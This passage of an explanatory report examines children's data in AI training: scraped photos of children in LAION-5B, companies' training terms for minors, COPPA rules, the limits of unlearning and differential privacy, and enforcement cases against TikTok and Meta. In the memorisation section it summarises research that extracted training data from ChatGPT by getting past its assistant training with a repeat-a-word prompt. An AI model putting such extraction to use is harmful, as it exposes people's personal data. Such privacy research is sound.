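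The risk scores in the Character.AI sale show the danger of such records. A score that helps staff notice a suicidal user also identifies that user to the database's next owner, and a list of such teenagers is extremely sensitive. A company can reduce the danger by keeping safety records apart from the memory that personalises replies, letting few people open them, committing to leave them out of any sale, and deleting them by a set date unless a court or an investigator needs them. These measures do not depend on a parent's consent, and refusing consent would not secure them, since it only keeps the child off the service. If a parent later asks for everything to be deleted, the company has to decide whether that includes a record of her daughter saying she wanted to die. Keeping such records for a short, fixed period and using them only for safety seems better than leaving the choice to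 the company, or to a parent the child may have been afraid of.

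## What happens when a child's data trains a model

Training is the hardest use of a child's data to undo, because a trained model has no entry for the child that a company could delete. Children's data reaches models in two ways. In chat training, a company uses children's conversations with its own service, under terms that someone clicked to accept. In web scraping, software copies pictures and text from websites without anyone asking the child or the parents.

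### Photographs from the web

In 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions taken from the public web. Developers trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, on parts of it. Human Rights Watch (2024), an international campaigning organisation, reported finding links to 170 photos of Brazilian children in the list. One photo showed a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the data embedded in the photo revealed both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born.

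In July 2024, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* reported 190 more photos in the LAION-5B dataset, all of Australian children. One caption gave the full names of two boys, their ages (3 and 4) and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch could not find this information anywhere else online. Another picture came from a YouTube video that its maker had marked "unlisted" to keep it out of search results. Families, schools and photographers had posted many of the pictures, some of them a decade before LAION-5B was created.

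For each country, Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. It did not say it chose them at random, so its findings show that the dataset contained identifiable children but not how many.

LAION had already withdrawn the dataset in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in it. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version the following August, without the 2,236 links that matched child-protection groups' lists of such images. It also removed all 399 links that Human Rights Watch had sent, although it found private information through only some of those. *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) counts the children in the photos rather than the links. The report welcomed the removal but pointed out that it could not undo the pictures'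 effect on models already trained on the old version.

LAION disputed that such models could reproduce personal data verbatim. It also argued that children and their guardians could best prevent misuse by taking the pictures off the web. That would keep a picture out of future crawls, but it would not affect a finished model or the copies developers had already downloaded. Parents would also have to know the picture was in the dataset. LAION's correction covered only its own list. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion links that overlaps heavily with LAION-5B. The researchers downloaded it in April 2025, eight months after LAION's clean-up, and found children's names, faces, birth certificates, passports and health information.

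Human Rights Watch connected the photos to sexual deepfakes that classmates had made of at least 85 Brazilian girls. The classmates used pictures from the girls' social media accounts, so keeping those girls out of the training data would not have protected them. But training on photos of children in general helps a model produce realistic images of any child.

Notice and consent hardly applies to scraping. COPPA covers information collected online from a child, but a scraper that copies a preschool's web page collects the information from the preschool. Hong and colleagues note that California's and Oregon's privacy laws exempt much "publicly available" information, though European law does not.

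On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's plan to train AI on public posts from its own platforms. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta promised clearer notices and an easier way to refuse, but kept it in place for data from under-18s, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*. Brazilian law requires companies to handle children's data in the children's best interests, and the regulator objected that Meta had not explained how the training would benefit them. Clearer notices and an easier way to refuse were therefore enough for adults' data but not for children's. The decision did not settle what would happen to any children's data Meta had already used. In December, the authority also barred X from using children's data for AI (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

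### Developers' terms for minors' chats

Companies' rules on chat training differ most for teenagers. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, which covers features introduced in August 2026, lists the training setting for a teenager's linked account as on by default. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* also reports that it is on. An older version of the help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed it as off. Either OpenAI changed the default or one of its pages was wrong, so a parent who relied on the older page could now be mistaken.

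A linked parent can turn the setting off, and the teenager cannot then turn it back on. But the teenager can end the parent's control at any time by unlinking the accounts, though OpenAI notifies the parent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the announcement of its version for minors, does not mention training.

Google's defaults are more protective. When it opened Gemini to children under 13 on parent-supervised accounts, it said it would not train its models on their data, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini AI now accessible to kids via Family Link*. Under Google's March 2025 privacy notice, the setting that saves Gemini activity was off by default for under-18s, but they could turn it on themselves. Google's May 2026 notice lets users decide whether their data improve its AI, but even if they refuse, Google can still anonymise their chats and use them to improve its services.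 For school accounts, Google promises not to train its general models on content without permission.

The table combines these rules with what King and colleagues found at the other four companies, whose terms may have changed since.

| Company | Under 13 | 13 to 17 | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not admitted | Training on by default; a linked parent can turn it off | 2026 |
| Google | Admitted under parental supervision; no training | Activity saving off by default; the teenager can turn it on | 2025, with a newer general notice from 2026 |
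| Microsoft | No training on signed-in users under 18 | No training on signed-in users under 18 | May 2025 |
| Meta | Not admitted | No separate rule, so probably the same as for adults | May 2025 |
| Amazon | Not admitted | No separate rule, so probably the same as for adults | May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Not admitted | Not admitted | 2025 |

Like memory settings, these terms depend on the age a child claimed at sign-up unless the company detects her real age. Google lets a 13-year-old agree to training without a parent, and OpenAI may train on a 13-year-old's chats unless somebody objects.

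### What the 2025 COPPA amendments require

For children under 13, the consent required depends on who trains the model. Under § 312.5(a)(2), an operator needs a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's data unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. In its 2025 notice, the FTC concluded that disclosing children's data "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral. The operator may not make the child's access depend on this consent. It can ask at sign-up or later, but the parent must take a separate action to agree and must know who will receive the data and why.

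Suppose a talking toy sends a child's words to an outside AI company, which generates the reply. Because the toy needs that transfer, the parent's general consent covers it. If the AI company also wants to keep the words to improve its own models, the toymaker needs the parent's separate consent. But COPPA defines disclosure as releasing personal information "in identifiable form", so a toymaker could argue that conversations with the names removed fall outside the rule, even if their content still identifies the child.

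The separate consent does not apply when an operator trains its own model, because it discloses nothing to a third party. It still has to follow the general rules:

- Its notice to the parent must explain how it intends to use the child's data. One consent can then cover both the chatbot and the training.
- It may not collect unnecessary data. The FTC calls this an "outright prohibition" that a parent's consent cannot waive. But a chatbot needs the child's messages to answer them, so this limit on collection does little to restrict what the company does with them afterwards.
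- It may keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes it collected them for, and never indefinitely. It must publish a policy that gives its reasons and a time limit.

The FTC had proposed a stricter version of the last rule, which would have barred operators from keeping children's data "for a secondary purpose". An advertising trade group asked whether improving a product would count as one. The FTC dropped the phrase and explained that an operator may keep data to improve its service if it lists that purpose in its notice. Common Sense Media had asked for guidance that most children's data used for machine learning should be de-identified and aggregated, but the FTC left the rule on necessary data unchanged.

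An operator can probably train its own model on an 11-year-old's conversations if it discloses this and gets a parent's consent. COPPA doesn't require it to let the parent accept the chatbot but refuse the training. The notice does not settle whether "improving the service" covers a general model that the company also sells to businesses, or whether an operator is still keeping a child's message after the deadline if its model has memorised it. In its case over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, the FTC objected to keeping children's recordings to improve the software, but that case concerned the recordings themselves.

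Disclosure adds risk because another company then holds the data. But the rule also favours large companies over small ones. A small toymaker that relies on another company's model has to ask the parent a second question, while a company with its own model can train on the child's words after asking once.

### Why a parent cannot withdraw the data

Under COPPA, parents can have their child's stored text deleted, but the company cannot simply reverse the changes that training on that text made to the model.

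A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old; x)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, x for a small batch of training text, and L for the prediction error on that batch. The gradient ∇L shows how changing each parameter would change the error, and η controls the size of the step. If the batch contains the girl's message about her mother, the message slightly changes billions of parameters. Training on the next batch starts from these changed parameters, so her message also affects every later adjustment. Even if the company had recorded her part of the adjustment, subtracting it at the end would not produce the model that would have existed without her message.

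The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the child's data. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, its 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million hours of processor time. Repeating that would take about 80 days on 16,000 processors. A company is unlikely to do this for one family, because it would cost about $62 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor per hour.

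However, companies train new models regularly and could leave withdrawn conversations out of the next one at little extra cost. The old model would remain in use for a while, and the new one would have to be built without copying from it. The company would also have to know which conversations were the girl's. Removing her account details from the training set protects her from people who read it, but also keeps the company from finding her messages when her mother withdraws consent. King and colleagues report that Google disconnects chats seen by human reviewers from the user's account.

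Changing a setting does not solve this either. OpenAI warns that a change to its parental controls may apply only to new conversations. If a mother turns off training in March, OpenAI may therefore still train on her child's January conversations that it has not yet used.

### What models memorise

Whether this matters to a child depends partly on whether anyone can extract her data from the model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated 600,000 passages, selected 1,800 that looked likely to be memorised, and confirmed that 604 contained text copied from the training data. Of these, 46 contained the names of people outside news stories and 32 contained contact details such as addresses and phone numbers.

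Later models are harder to test for memorised text because companies train them to behave as assistants and to refuse some requests. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues overcame this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and about 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information. The assistant training made the memorised text harder to reach but did not remove it. This weakens the reassurance in Anthropic's policy, quoted by King and colleagues, that the company trains its models not to repeat personal data.

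Image generators can also copy their training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, and found about 100 near-identical copies. LAION was therefore wrong if it meant that such copying is impossible, but copying was rare even among these images. A family photo that appears once in the dataset is much less likely to be reproduced.

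Repetition matters for text as well. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models generate a passage appearing ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once. A model would probably never reproduce the girl's single remark about the hospital word for word. It is more likely to reproduce the full name and school of a child who regularly gives them to a companion app in the same words.

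Evidence on detecting whether a single text was in the training data is also fairly reassuring. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that existing methods mostly did little better than guessing. None of these experiments used children's conversations, and all of them tested models that are now old. They show only what researchers managed to extract, and a better method might find more.

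### What unlearning can do

Unlearning is meant to remove particular data from a trained model without fully retraining it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part, and combining the models' answers. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model trained on it. This removes the record's influence completely, but it was only 4.6 times faster than full retraining on a simple dataset and 1.4 times faster on a harder image task. Chatbots get much of their ability from training one large model on all the data, so splitting the data this way would make them worse.

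Other methods change a trained model until it behaves as if it had not seen the data. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich used about one hour of processor time to make a Llama 2 model largely unable to continue or discuss the Harry Potter books, while its scores on general tests barely changed. The original training had taken more than 184,000 hours of processor time.

Stricter tests have been less encouraging. *MUSE* (2024) compared eight unlearning methods. Most reduced the model's ability to repeat the text, but only one avoided leaving strong evidence of what the model had been made to forget. The methods also often damaged the model's other abilities and worked poorly when deletion requests came one after another, as they would at a service with millions of families. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that ordinary compression,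 which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, can undo unlearning. Models that had kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget had 83% of it after compression.

Unlearning can make a model much less likely to repeat a child's words, which is useful when someone discovers a leak. But with current methods for large models, a company cannot guarantee a parent that the data no longer have any influence. Regulators can instead order the company to destroy the whole model, a much blunter remedy.

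### Differential privacy and VaultGemma

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. Let M be a training procedure that includes random noise, and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private, with the limits ε and δ, if for every such D, D′ and S

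P[M(D)∈S] ≤ e^ε·P[M(D′)∈S] + δ

P means probability. If ε is close to 0, then e^ε is close to 1, and the procedure is almost as likely to produce any given model with the record as without it. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. Developers usually achieve this by measuring how much each record would change the parameters, reducing any change above a fixed size, and adding random noise to the total.

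Unlike an unlearning test, a differential privacy guarantee does not depend on which extraction method someone tries. It also makes withdrawing consent less important, because refusing beforehand would have made little difference to the model. But it covers only what the developer counts as one record.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a language model with one billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy limits are ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one record to the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny δ. When Google gave the model 50 tokens from a training document, it found no sign that the model had memorised the next 50. The noise added during training made the model less capable, and Google judged it to be about as capable as models trained without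 such protection some five years earlier.

One record in VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. The girl would write far more than that. If each of her 3,600 messages in a school year contains 150 tokens with its reply, her conversations would fill about 527 sequences. To find the protection for several sequences, the formula can be applied once for each. For k sequences this gives

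P[M(D)∈S] ≤ e^(kε)·P[M(D_k)∈S] + δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

where D_k is the training set without those k sequences. With VaultGemma's limits, the first multiplier is 7.4 for one sequence, 55 for two and about 485 million for ten. At 13 sequences the last term is greater than 1, so the formula rules out nothing, since no probability can be higher than 1. The guarantee for one sequence therefore gives no useful guarantee for all 527.

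This is a worst-case calculation, and a more exact analysis of Google's training method would give better figures. It does not mean a model trained this way would reveal the girl's secrets, and Google did not train VaultGemma on private chats. Google acknowledged that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences, and that protecting all of a user's text together is better when the developer knows which text belongs to whom.

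A chatbot company knows at first which account each conversation belongs to, so it could count everything a child has written as one record. Google has done something similar with the small models that suggest the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). Protecting a user's whole history usually takes more noise than protecting one sequence, and chatbot models are far larger than Gboard's. Even this would not fully protect a classmate whose eating disorder several friends discuss from their own accounts, because each friend's conversations count as a separate record.

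### The case for training on children's data

Leaving children out of training data can also harm them. Speech recognition developed mainly on adults' voices makes more mistakes with children, whose voices are higher and whose pronunciation varies more. A child too young to type may depend on speech recognition. In *Kid-Whisper* (2023), Attia, Liu and colleagues trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, further on recordings of primary school pupils talking to a science tutoring program. The share of words it got wrong fell from 13.9% to 9.1% in a small version and from 13.2% to 8.6% in a larger one. The improvement carried over to other collections of children's speech.

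Safety filters have a similar problem. In *YouthSafe* (2025), Yu and colleagues labelled 12,449 conversation snippets with 78 types of risk to young people, including grooming and emotional over-reliance on a chatbot. Widely used filters missed many of these risks, and a filter trained to detect them did considerably better.

Consent works fairly well for speech recognition. The recordings behind *Kid-Whisper* came from about 1,300 pupils, and a researcher can ask that many families about one defined purpose. Families can also realistically withdraw, because further training of a small recogniser costs far less than training a chatbot, so the developer can repeat it without one child's recordings. The main weakness is that families who volunteer may not represent children with speech impairments or less common accents, so developers would have to recruit them deliberately. Operators cannot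 simply reuse recordings they already have, because the 2025 amendments let them take a child's voice request without a parent's consent only if they delete the recording immediately after answering.

Consent works less well for collecting the data that trains safety filters. Few volunteers will write to a chatbot during a crisis, and a child who is afraid of a parent cannot ask that parent for permission to train on the conversation.

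Filtering personal details out of the data helps, but it cannot reliably remove everything that identifies a child. Hong and colleagues estimate that the face-blurring software used on the CommonPool dataset missed at least 100 million faces. Of 139 photos with faces that they checked, the software had marked faces in only 119. They also cite research in which removing some personal information led a model to memorise more of what was left. In a conversation, a child's story can identify them even without a name, and a speech recogniser must be trained on recordings of the voice, so the voice cannot be filtered out.

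Synthetic data, which a model writes in place of real children, avoids exposing new conversations. It helps developers build a first version of a safety filter because they can produce thousands of examples of rare dangers. But the model may have been trained on children's posts scraped from the web, and it can imitate children only as well as its training allows. Driscoll and colleagues, for example, discarded more than half of the exchanges their model wrote. Developers still need some real messages to find out whether the filter works on what children write.

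A company could test a safety filter on a small set of conversations that its safety staff have already reviewed, keep that set apart from all other training data, and delete it by a fixed date. If the company also trains the filter on these conversations, it can build the filter to return only a risk label. Users then couldn't make the filter repeat a child's message, although a determined attacker might still learn something from the labels. A company can improve its safety filter or speech recogniser without training its general chatbot on everything children type.

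## What enforcement of children's privacy law has achieved

Only public authorities can enforce COPPA, so parents cannot sue under it. The FTC investigates, the Justice Department usually brings the cases in which the FTC wants a penalty, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. A court can impose more than $50,000 for each violation, so a service with a million under-13 accounts could in theory owe tens of billions of dollars. Companies almost always settle for far less, accept an order that a court or the FTC can enforce, and usually admit nothing, so no court has ruled on most of the allegations described below.

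### The main cases since 2019

| Case | Alleged conduct | Where consent failed | Payment | Main terms of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical.ly, 2019 | Collected young children's names, email addresses and other data | Knew children were using the app but did not ask parents | $5.7 million | Destroy under-13s' data; report for ten years |
| YouTube, 2019 | Tracked viewers of children's channels to target advertisements | Called itself a general-audience service and asked no parent | $170 million | Let channels label videos made for children |
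| Everalbum, 2021 (not a children's case) | Used customers' photos to develop face recognition | Said face recognition was off unless users turned it on | None | Delete the data and the models |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight | Sign-up page made it easy to claim to be over 13 | $1.5 million | Delete the data and the models |
| Epic Games, 2022 | Collected Fortnite players' data and let strangers talk to children by default | Did not notify parents and made deletion hard | $275 million | Voice and text chat off by default for under-18s |
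| Edmodo, 2023 | Used pupils' data for advertising | Left teachers to obtain consent | $6 million, suspended | Demand no unnecessary data; delete models built without authorisation |
| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | Kept children's voice recordings indefinitely | Did not fully carry out parents' deletion requests | $25 million | Delete inactive child profiles; no training on data users had asked it to delete |
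| Disney, 2025 | Left the children's label off some YouTube videos | Without the label, YouTube targeted advertisements at viewers | $10 million | Review how it labels videos |
| Apitor, 2025 | Let a Chinese company collect children's locations through a robot-toy app | Did not tell or ask parents | $500,000, suspended | Make outside software comply with COPPA |
| Sendit, 2025 | Collected under-13s' data through an anonymous messaging app | Did not ask parents even when users gave an age under 13 | Lawsuit | None at filing |
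| TikTok, 2026 | Opened ordinary accounts for under-13s | Did not ask parents and ignored deletion requests | $300 million, plus $100 million on a condition | No new duties announced |
| Meta, 2026 (state case) | Collected under-13s' data and designed apps that encouraged excessive use | Said COPPA's consent rules did not apply to it | Up to $17.1 billion | Age checks, time limits and an independent auditor |

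Several of these companies never asked parents for consent. Others had a consent process that did not work. The FTC alleged that hundreds of Kurbo users who had signed up as over 13 later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13, and kept their access. Edmodo, which ran an online classroom platform, told schools in its terms of service that they were responsible for getting parents' consent. Amazon let parents delete a child's Alexa recordings but kept written transcripts of some of them.

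The YouTube case had the clearest effect on a whole industry. From January 2020, YouTube treated anyone watching a video labelled as made for children as a child, and stopped showing personalised advertisements on those videos. This protected children whose parents had never heard of COPPA, because it did not depend on knowing a viewer's age. But *COPPAcalypse?*, by the economists Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and colleagues, found that channels for children produced 13% less content after the change and that their views fell by 22%. The change also relied on channels to label their videos honestly. The FTC alleged that YouTube had told Disney in 2020 that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 of Disney's videos, and that Disney kept mislabelling others.

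### TikTok from 2019 to 2026

Millions of American children used Musical.ly, an app for sharing short videos. Until October 2016, the app showed users a list of others within 50 miles, whom they could follow or message, according to PPC Land's *TikTok pays 400 million* (2026). The company received thousands of complaints from parents whose children had opened accounts without telling them. The Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok in 2018.

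In March 2019 a federal court in Los Angeles entered an order that the company had agreed to. The company had to pay $5.7 million, almost twice the largest earlier penalty under COPPA. It also had to destroy data from children under 13, remove the accounts of users whose age it could not identify, keep records showing that it complied with COPPA, and submit sworn compliance reports for ten years.

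Five years later the government sued again, alleging that TikTok had broken both COPPA and the 2019 order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) describes failures at each stage of the process:

- **Sign-up:** Until at least late 2020, a child who entered a birth date under 13 could start again and enter an older one. Until at least May 2022, users could avoid the question by logging in with an Instagram or Google account. These policies produced millions of accounts whose owners' ages TikTok did not know.
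- **Kids Mode:** TikTok offered a restricted version to children who gave their real age, but did not notify their parents or ask for consent. Until at least mid-2020 it shared some of these children's data with Facebook and a marketing company, partly to bring back those who had stopped using the app.
- **Parents' requests:** If a profile did not plainly state that its owner was under 13, TikTok asked the parent to sign a second form under penalty of perjury. It kept the account if the parent did not reply. In a sample of about 1,700 children's accounts that had drawn complaints and deletion requests, about 500 were still active in November 2021.
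- **Moderation:** For some periods, reviewers spent an average of five to seven seconds on each account that the software had flagged. When moderators of videos tagged one as showing a child under 13, the tag did not reach the team that could delete the account until at least October 2022.

The 2019 order also failed to produce the evidence it was meant to. The U.S. Department of Justice could not say how many violations there had been, because TikTok had not kept the required records. Children's data remained in databases after TikTok had supposedly deleted their accounts, and the company could not explain why. TikTok's internal figures suggested that many users were under 13, since in 2020 it classified millions more American users as 14 or younger than there were 13- and 14-year-olds in the country.

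The two sides settled on 21 August 2026, with no finding that TikTok had broken the law. TikTok agreed to pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million if the court ended the 2019 order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026). Sasipornkarn (2026) noted in *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case* that the department had specified no other action against the company. Constantin (2026) calculated in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* that the conditional payment was about 17 times the original penalty. About two and a half years of reporting remained, so the government would receive roughly $40 million for each year of supervision it gave up.

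The government argued that the order had become unnecessary. Since January 2026 an American-controlled joint venture had run TikTok in the United States, with ByteDance holding 19.9%. According to PPC Land's summary of a TikTok employee's sworn declaration, the company had asked every user without a recorded birth date to provide one, and banned those who did not reply or were under 13. It also used AI to look for signs of age in profiles, captions and direct messages, with two levels of human review. The declaration included no figures for how many children these checks missed or how many teenagers they wrongly flagged. The government also pointed out that COPPA would still bind TikTok without the order. But the government would then have to bring a new case over any violation, whereas a company that breaks a court order can be held in contempt.

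In a tentative ruling on 18 September, Judge George Wu wrote that without more detail the court could not determine that the settlement was "a durable remedy" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). At a hearing on 21 September, he said he would not end the order just because the Justice Department had asked, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

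MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) describes the judge as rejecting the whole $400 million deal, while Law360 reports only that he refused to end the order. Before the hearing, PPC Land wrote that if he refused, the government would keep the $300 million and the order would stay in force until 2029. If that is right, TikTok must keep reporting and does not owe the last $100 million unless the court reverses its decision.

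### The states' case against Meta

In 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court over Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to encourage compulsive use by young people, misled the public about the harm, and collected the data of children under 13 in violation of COPPA. Meta said its actions had been "reasonable and lawful at all times", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026).

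In the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on several parts of the COPPA claim against Meta before trial. Meta did not dispute that it had not followed COPPA's rules on notice and parental consent, because it argued that the rules did not apply to it. The judge left for trial the questions of whether Meta's apps were partly directed to children and whether Meta had actual knowledge of children's ages.

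The evidence about Meta shows how hard the actual knowledge test is to apply. When a user changed their birth date to one under 13, Meta locked the account and gave them 30 days to prove they were older. If they did not, Meta scheduled the account for deletion, kept the data for another 45 days and then took 90 days to erase it, about five and a half months in all. The states argued that Meta knew such users were children. Meta replied that many were adults, citing an employee's finding that 70% of accounts changed in this way seemed to be involved in fraud, with users who wanted Meta to delete their history.

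The judge also held that deliberately avoiding a fact counts as actual knowledge. The states had alleged that Meta deliberately avoided learning which users were children by not acting on accounts linked to ones it had already identified as children's. They cited an internal memo from 2020 warning that the risk of breaking COPPA "incentivizes not knowing".

For AI, the most important part of the ruling concerns data a company already holds. The states claimed that Meta kept training AI models on users' data after determining that those users were probably under 13. Meta denied this and argued that COPPA did not cover data it had collected before learning a user's age. The judge rejected that argument because COPPA requires consent for using a child's data as well as for collecting it, and a service usually has to collect something before it can tell who is a child. She added that under the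 FTC's rule, a company that discovers a user is a child cannot keep or use the data without following COPPA. If other courts agree, a chatbot company that learns a user is 11 could not train a model on her old messages unless a parent consented. But one district court's reading does not bind other courts, and the case ended before a verdict.

Meta settled on 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial began. It will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas under a separate agreement, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The payments settle design and deception claims as well as privacy claims, so they do not show how much Meta is paying for the privacy claims alone.

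The terms of Meta's settlement with the states go well beyond notice and consent. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a daily limit of two hours for under-18s and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also detect and remove under-13s, and an independent auditor with broad access to the company's information can report concerns to the attorneys general. EPIC, a US privacy group, said in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more would be needed to address "abusive underlying data practices".

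The states gave up some of their power to enforce COPPA in exchange for better age checks. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*, they released certain claims over the data Meta needs to detect children under 13, and Meta's promise to build its detection model depended on that release. The FTC made a similar concession when it promised not to act against companies that collect data only to check age.

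### Penalties compared with revenue

A simple way to judge a penalty is to ask how long the company takes to earn it:

time = penalty ÷ annual revenue × 365 days

YouTube earned $15.15 billion from advertising in 2019, so its $170 million penalty equalled about four days of that revenue. Amazon's revenue in 2022 was $514 billion, so the $25 million it paid over Alexa equalled about 26 minutes. Amazon's penalty looks smaller partly because its revenue figure covers everything the company sells. The FTC alleged that more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, so the penalty was about $31 per child.

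It is fairer to compare a penalty with what the company earned from the children concerned. *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth* (Raffoul et al., 2023) estimates that YouTube made about $959 million in 2022 from American users aged 12 and under. The 2019 penalty equals about 65 days of that revenue. The estimate relies on surveys and market data because platforms do not publish revenue by age, and not all of the revenue came from unlawful tracking. But the penalty covered several years of alleged violations, so it probably took only a small part of what YouTube had earned from children.

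The law allows much larger penalties. At the 2024 maximum of $51,744 per violation, TikTok's $300 million would cover only about 5,800 violations, and the government had alleged that millions of children were using the app. Courts must consider a company's ability to pay and other factors, so a penalty near the maximum was unlikely. A trial would also have taken time, and the government might have lost. But a company that compares the cost of asking millions of parents for consent with the penalties in the table could reasonably decide to risk a penalty.

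Edmodo and Apitor, both small companies, could not afford their penalties, so the government suspended the penalties. The only real consequences for the companies were the duties in their orders.

### Orders to destroy models

A model deletion order is meant to remove what a company gained from unlawful data, because deleting only the data would let the company keep a product built with them. The FTC used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, and developed it in the Everalbum case.

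Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. The 2021 order required it to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the numerical descriptions it had made of faces without users' express consent, and any model or algorithm developed even partly with users' photos or videos. The company had 90 days to destroy the models and had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

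In 2022, the FTC for the first time required a company in a children's privacy case to destroy any algorithms built from improperly collected data. The company was WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which owned the Kurbo app and also had to delete the data it had collected without proper parental consent. In 2023, Edmodo had to destroy models built from pupils' data that neither a parent nor a school had authorised it to collect.

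The FTC checks compliance mainly through the company's own sworn reports and records. It can demand documents, and a false report can lead to further penalties, but the orders do not provide for an outside technical expert to examine the company's systems. TikTok's case suggests that these checks may reveal little. Its 2019 order covered ordinary data and accounts, which are much easier to find than the influence of data on a model, yet the government alleged years later that TikTok had failed to delete them or keep adequate records.

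Applying a deletion order to a large chatbot would be much harder. The FTC would have to establish which models were trained on the children's conversations. Developers often build one model from another or train it on another's outputs, so an order that named only the original could leave most of its abilities in use in other models. If the company had published the model's parameters, it could not recall the copies. Cases also take years, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time a judge signs the order. An effective order would therefore have to cover successor models.

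Retraining a model the size of Llama 3.1 without certain children's data would cost about $62 million at the rental price assumed earlier, more than twice what Amazon paid over Alexa. The threat of an order to destroy a model could therefore deter a company more than a penalty would. But a regulator may hesitate to issue such an order, because destroying a chatbot would take it away from millions of people who had nothing to do with the violation. Amazon's settlement required it to delete certain data and to stop improving its products with data that users had asked it to delete, but did not require it to destroy Alexa's models.

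These orders also depend on the consent rule they enforce. In the Kurbo case, WW had to destroy models because it had not properly asked parents for consent. If parents had agreed to a notice that mentioned improving the product, the FTC would have had much less reason to object to the same models.

### How many services comply

Individual cases show what regulators found, but not how common violations are. The best-known audit, *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (Reyes et al., 2018), tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children. The researchers ran the apps on phones modified to record which data each app used and where it sent them, while software tapped the screen at random. Random taps cannot give a parent's verifiable consent, so the apps sent any personal data without it.

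Most of the apps were potentially violating COPPA, mainly because their developers had used ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies. About 5% shared location or contact details without consent, and 19% sent personal data through outside code whose terms prohibited its use in children's apps. Apps certified by FTC-approved industry programmes did not do much better. The researchers wrote "potentially" because COPPA lets an operator use some identifiers to run its service without asking a parent, and a test of network traffic cannot always show how the recipient used them.

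Later audits still found problems in children's apps. In *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!*, Sun, Xue and colleagues (2023) examined 20,195 Google Play apps made for children or for audiences that included them. Of those in the store's family category, 81% contained tracking software, which the store's rules restricted, and about 4% requested access to location. Finding a tracker in an app's code does not prove that it sent a child's data, so these figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2018.

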